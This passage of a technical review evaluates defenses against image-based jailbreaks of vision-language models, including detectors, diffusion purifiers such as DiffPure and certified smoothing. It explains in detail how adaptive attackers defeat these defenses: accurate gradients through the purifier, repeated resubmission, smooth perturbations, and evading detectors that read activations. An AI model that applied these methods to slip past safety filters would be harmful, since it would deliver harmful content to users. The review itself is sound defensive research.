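| JailGuard | 14.0% | 2.2% | 44.0% | 15.2–21.2 |
| CIDER | 0% | 4.3% | 0% | 0.8–1.4 |
| HiddenDetect | 80.2% | 14.8% | 69.5% | 0.4–0.9 |
| LoD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.3–0.6 |

JailGuard was by far the slowest detector here, at 15 seconds or more per input, so its estimate of one to two seconds depends on running the variants together. Its results also depended heavily on which harmless questions were used. Liang and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5. On LLaVA, JailGuard's AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.49 when they drew the harmless questions from MM-Vet2, a benchmark of open-ended questions. This fits the false alarms that Zhang and colleagues described.

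LoD's perfect scores call for some caution, partly because its developers ran the test. Also, every attack was built on a harmful request, while the harmless inputs were ordinary questions about pictures. A detector could therefore separate the two groups by recognising dangerous topics, whether or not the image had any effect. An operator may still want to catch such requests, but the test doesn't show whether LoD would also flag a legitimate question about a dangerous topic, such as a nurse asking about overdoses.

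HiddenDetect's results suggest that this matters. On LLaVA, its AUROC was 0.997 for separating typographic and generated attack images from MM-Vet questions. It fell to 0.868 on XSTest, a set of text prompts that tests whether a model refuses safe requests that sound dangerous. On Qwen-VL, the figures were 0.910 and 0.762.

Detectors that read activations can also fail when their threshold has to be set in advance. *SALLIE* (2026) reports an F1 score of only 0.11 for HiddenDetect on visual attacks. F1 combines precision and recall at one threshold. The paper's new detector, also called SALLIE, scored 0.96 with the open model Phi-3.5. It caught all 646 visual attacks but also flagged 34% of harmless images. Those figures imply that there were about four attacks for every harmless image, which kept the F1 score high despite the false alarms. With Gemma-3, SALLIE caught 71% of the attacks and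 flagged no harmless images.

The most relevant comparison for typographic images comes from *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which tested JailGuard and CIDER on GPT-4o, a commercial model, against four attacks that use no optimised noise. Four of the researchers also worked on JailGuard. JailGuard cut the success rate of CS-DJ, which distracts the model with a collage of pictures, from 23.0% to 3.1%. It barely reduced the success rates of FigStep (9.7% to 9.1%) and an attack that disguises the request and has the model decode it (56.6% to 56.1%). CIDER's results were almost the same. Large printed letters remain legible after a blur or a reduction in colours, so the model gives much the same answer to each altered copy and JailGuard lets the image through.

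## Do these defenses hold when the attacker knows about them?

Nearly all the attack images in the tests so far were made without considering the defense. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense, which can make it much more successful. Shopping agents, for example, are AI systems that read web pages as images, and an altered product photo can make them choose the wrong product. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on Qwen3-VL in which altered photos succeeded 93.3% of the time. JPEG compression cut this to 21.6%, but success rose to 53.3% when the attackers allowed for the compression while making the image.

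Qi and colleagues warned that an adaptive attack might defeat DiffPure, but they didn't try one. Schaeffer and colleagues recommended detecting image jailbreaks but tested no filter. Most of the evidence about DiffPure therefore comes from image classifiers, which researchers have attacked through the purifier since 2022.

### Why a weak test makes a defense look strong

Most attacks on images follow the gradient, so a defense can stop them by making the gradient useless. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. New attacks that worked around this defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The protected classifiers had still been vulnerable, but the original attacks couldn't find the weakness. Rando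 and colleagues' attack on Chameleon used a similar workaround.

Random defenses also make attacks harder because the gradient changes every time the defense runs, but an attacker can average it over many runs. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that many defenses based on random edits were weak enough to break without averaging. They also found that random edits protect a model less as the model gets better at coping with them. This is a concern for DiffPure-VLM, which relies partly on training the model to cope with noise.

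### DiffPure's record on image classifiers

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against an adaptive attack. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, they reported a robust accuracy (the share of inputs still labelled correctly under attack) of 70.64%. But DiffPure runs a large neural network up to hundreds of times per image, so calculating a gradient through the whole process takes a lot of memory, and the gradient can become extremely small or large along the way. Nie and colleagues saved memory by using a numerical method that, in practice, only approximates the gradient.

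*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) calculates the gradient in segments and adds intermediate goals to keep the signal useful, which reduced robust accuracy to 46.88%. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) reduced it to 46.84% by calculating gradients directly through a shortened version of the purification process. When Lee and Kim used the older gradient method, the same type of attack left accuracy at 74.38%, so poor gradients explain much of the earlier result.

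In *ADBM* (2024), Li, Sun and colleagues re-evaluated DiffPure and found a robust accuracy of about 41% to 46% in most settings. Making the attack longer or averaging over more random runs didn't lower the figure further, which suggested that the tests had finally measured DiffPure's true robustness. However, they still judged each image by a single random purification.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that such tests understate the risk from an attacker who resubmits the same image. If a defense stops each attempt with an independent probability of 0.9, the chance that it stops ten in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the attacker gets through at least once about 65% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, because some images are much harder to clean than others, but a chatbot user can often retry easily and needs only one harmful answer.

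In *DiffBreak* (2024, published at NeurIPS 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu combined repeated testing with more accurate gradients. They purified each image ten times and counted a failure if the classifier mislabelled any of the ten copies. They also tested a majority vote among the copies. The table compares results for the same CIFAR-10 classifier. The 2022 and 2023 figures above are for a smaller one.

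| Test of DiffPure | How the test judged an image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | One purified copy | 71.3% |
| Lee and Kim | One purified copy | 51.1% |
| Kang and colleagues | One purified copy | 45.3% |
| Li and colleagues | One purified copy | 45.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | All ten copies must be correct | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Majority of ten copies | 39.5% |
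| Kassis and colleagues, smooth perturbation | Majority of 128 copies | 3.1% |

The gap between 17.2% and 39.5% shows roughly how much an attacker gains by resubmitting an image. For about 22% of the images, the attack could cause an occasional error but couldn't mislead most of the copies. A majority vote removes much of that advantage, but it would be harder to use with a vision-language model because the operator would need several written answers to each request and a way to compare them, which is close to what JailGuard already does.

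In the last row, Kassis and colleagues used a perturbation that changes smoothly from one pixel to the next. They limited it with a measure of how similar two images look to people, instead of a fixed limit on the change to each pixel. With a majority vote in place, accuracy fell to 0% for all three classifiers tested on ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs. DiffPure's noise varies independently from pixel to pixel, so it disrupts fine patterns more than broad ones. UltraBreak's jailbreak images, which also vary smoothly, may be harder to purify for the same reason.

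Kassis and colleagues also offer an explanation for why purification fails. The diffusion model is a neural network whose estimates depend on the image it receives, so an attacker who calculates gradients through the whole process can find an image that makes the model produce a misleading picture. This contradicts the original argument for DiffPure, which assumes that the diffusion model always moves an image toward ordinary pictures. In their account, the attack works through the purifier, so the classifier need not be the main target.

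They support this with a theorem that an ordinary gradient attack already optimises the whole purification process, though the theorem doesn't show how often the attack will succeed. Their experiments are stronger evidence. Once they had corrected the gradients, attacks with special additions to steer the diffusion process did little or no better than a standard attack, and sometimes did worse.

### Better purifiers and certified guarantees

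DiffPure uses a diffusion model trained without attacked images. ADBM, Li and colleagues' purifier, trains the model to turn noisy attacked images back into clean ones. It raised average robust accuracy across three types of perturbation on CIFAR-10 from 49.1% to 53.5%, with almost no loss on clean images. The gain extended to two types absent from its training. The classifier still mislabeled nearly half of the attacked images, so it is not secure.

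Another approach is to add more noise and then guide the image back toward the upload to preserve its content, but this can also restore the attack. Lee and Kim tested GDMP, a purifier that works this way, and found a robust accuracy of 24.06%. It was 38.44% without the guidance and 6.88% with a different measure of similarity to the upload. Removing the attack would also conflict with preserving the content in a VLM, since an operator wants the purified image to keep every letter of a user's document.

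Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, try to resolve this by pulling the image toward a point near the upload but not exactly on it, and stopping the correction before the last steps. When the correction continued to the end, robust accuracy was close to zero because the diffusion model rebuilt the attacker's pattern. With the early stop, NADD kept 59.52% robust accuracy under the kind of attack that left DiffPure at 46.84%. It took 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure.

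Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to NADD's noise and correction steps to future research. The history of MimicDiffusion, another purifier that uses the uploaded image as a guide, suggests that such attacks could matter a great deal. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of about 92%, but Kassis and colleagues found that the original test had omitted the gradients passing through the guide. When they restored those gradients and counted the defense as failing if any of 128 purified copies failed, accuracy fell below 5%.

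A certified defense avoids this cycle of claims and new attacks by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. The usual method, randomized smoothing, classifies thousands of noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. DiffSmooth and similar methods add a diffusion model to clean the copies. In the basic form of the guarantee, the label cannot change if the perturbation is smaller than

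r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of any other label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The size of the perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and p₁ and p₂ are 99.9% and 0.1%, the guarantee covers perturbations up to a size of about 3.1. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, and changing each by 16/255, the smallest budget that Qi and colleagues used against MiniGPT-4, gives a perturbation of size 24. The guarantee falls far short of that even under these generous assumptions. It also has little meaning for a jailbreak image with no limit on its changes, because such an image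 need not resemble any clean picture.

### What carries over to vision-language models

The classifier results don't measure how often jailbreaks get through DiffPure. Attacking a classifier is easier in some ways, because any wrong label counts as a success, while a jailbreak must produce a long answer of a particular kind. But the attacker must also keep the changes to the image nearly invisible, which isn't necessary when attacking a chatbot.

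Adversarial images can still steer a VLM after purification. *PureProof* (CVPR 2026) describes an attack that makes a model interpret an image as content the attacker chose. The attacker doesn't need the target model's weights, and uses a stand-in diffusion model to prepare the image for purification. The tests covered the open models LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, MiniGPT-4, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, and the commercial models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one example, GPT-5 described a picture of a chameleon on a leaf as a bathroom sink area, and DiffPure didn't restore the correct description.

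The researchers also adapted the gradient method from DiffBreak to the same task and compared it with *PureProof* by how closely the model's text matched the attacker's. After DiffPure, *PureProof* scored 0.598 on LLaVA-1.5 and 0.449 on Qwen3-VL, while the adapted method scored 0.504 and 0.363. These are similarity scores, so they don't measure how often either attack succeeded.

The attack also produces false descriptions rather than jailbreaks. False descriptions may transfer more easily because different models largely agree on what a picture shows, whereas a jailbreak also has to overcome a particular model's refusals. Still, the attack shows that a perturbation can survive diffusion even when the attacker has no access to the target's weights, which removes one reason to expect purification to stop jailbreak images.

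Purification can still do well against an attacker who doesn't expect it. Lin, Guo and colleagues attacked 60 shopping pages with a perturbation budget of 64/255, using images designed to survive compression, resizing, noise and blur, but not diffusion. With a recent diffusion purifier, the agent chose the right product on 85.0% of the pages. With simpler filters that did no more harm to clean pages, it did so on at most 40.0%. The purifier worked on overlapping tiles at full resolution, which helped preserve text. It lowered accuracy on TextVQA by 4.0 percentage points, compared with 35.7 when the researchers first shrank each image to 256 by 256 pixels, as DiffPure-VLM does. But the 4.0-point drop came from a vote among 20 purified copies, each of which took about 1.4 seconds to make.

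Keeping the defense secret therefore helps an operator somewhat. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, DiffPure kept about 92% accuracy in Li and colleagues' tests against attackers who didn't know about it. Lee and Kim's attack, which used full knowledge of the defense, reduced accuracy to 34.30% at a slightly different noise setting. But an attacker may not need every detail. When Lee and Kim prepared images with a different denoising procedure from the defense's, robust accuracy was 46.68%, only slightly higher than the 44.77% when the procedures matched.

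The diffusion models that operators would use to purify images are often public, so an attacker could rebuild the whole system if the VLM is public too. The attack would take a lot of compute, because each improvement to the image requires many runs of the purifier. But the attacker can do this computation in advance, and the single image that Qi and colleagues made for MiniGPT-4 worked with many different requests. If the VLM's weights are secret, the attacker must also overcome the problems that Schaeffer and colleagues found in transferring jailbreak images between VLMs.

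The newer purifiers for VLMs have had less scrutiny. Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP against attackers who knew about it, but on image captioning and questions about images, not jailbreaks. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses that use diffusion models, no published adaptive attack has broken CoDefend, though that may only be because few people have tried. Combining several other kinds of safeguards hasn't solved the problem either. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 52.8% success rate against commercial VLMs protected this way.

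### Detectors against an informed attacker

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that for classifiers, the problems of recognising an attack and undoing it are closely linked. If a detector and classifier together never accept a wrong label when an attacker changes an image by up to a distance ε, they can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2 without rejecting anything.

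To label an image, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. It will find one, because the clean original is in range. Any other accepted image it finds is at most ε from the original, so its label must also be right. The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof means that a near-perfect detector could be turned into a classifier much more robust than anyone knows how to build by other means. Jailbreaks have neither a correct label nor a fixed ε, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. It is still a reason to doubt high detection rates from tests without an adaptive attack.

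Published adaptive tests of image-jailbreak detectors are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues ran one on JailGuard, but only with 200 text prompts. Accuracy fell by up to 6 percentage points, which is encouraging for text. The result is weak evidence about images, because an attacker can adjust pixels much more finely than text. An attacker who knew about JailGuard would look for an image that still works after a blur, a rotation or a reduction in colours. UltraBreak's images would be a good first test, because the method already optimises them to withstand rotation.

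Because JailGuard chooses its edits at random, an attacker can also resubmit a flagged image in the hope that it passes on another try. At JailGuard's recall of 88.25%, an adversarial image would get through at least once in ten attempts 71% of the time if misses were independent. The true figure is probably lower, because some images will be caught every time. An operator could suspend users after repeated flags, but at JailGuard's false positive rate, a user who uploaded ten harmless images would be flagged about twice on average.

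Other detectors score well against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. *FeatureLens* (2025) presents a small classifier that examines only the image. It was right 86.82% of the time on images made with Qi and colleagues' method when the changes were limited to 16/255, and 98.20% of the time when they were unlimited. But its training images came from the same attack, and an attacker who knew about the detector could keep to the smaller limit or optimise the image to fool both the detector and the VLM.

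Liang and colleagues tested LoD on attacks that it hadn't trained on, including one that optimises an image and a text prefix together. However, all five attacks in their comparison were older than LoD, so none could have been designed to evade it. If a detector reads the model's activations, an attacker who knows about it and has the model's weights can use gradients to search for an image that produces a harmful answer while keeping the detector's score low.
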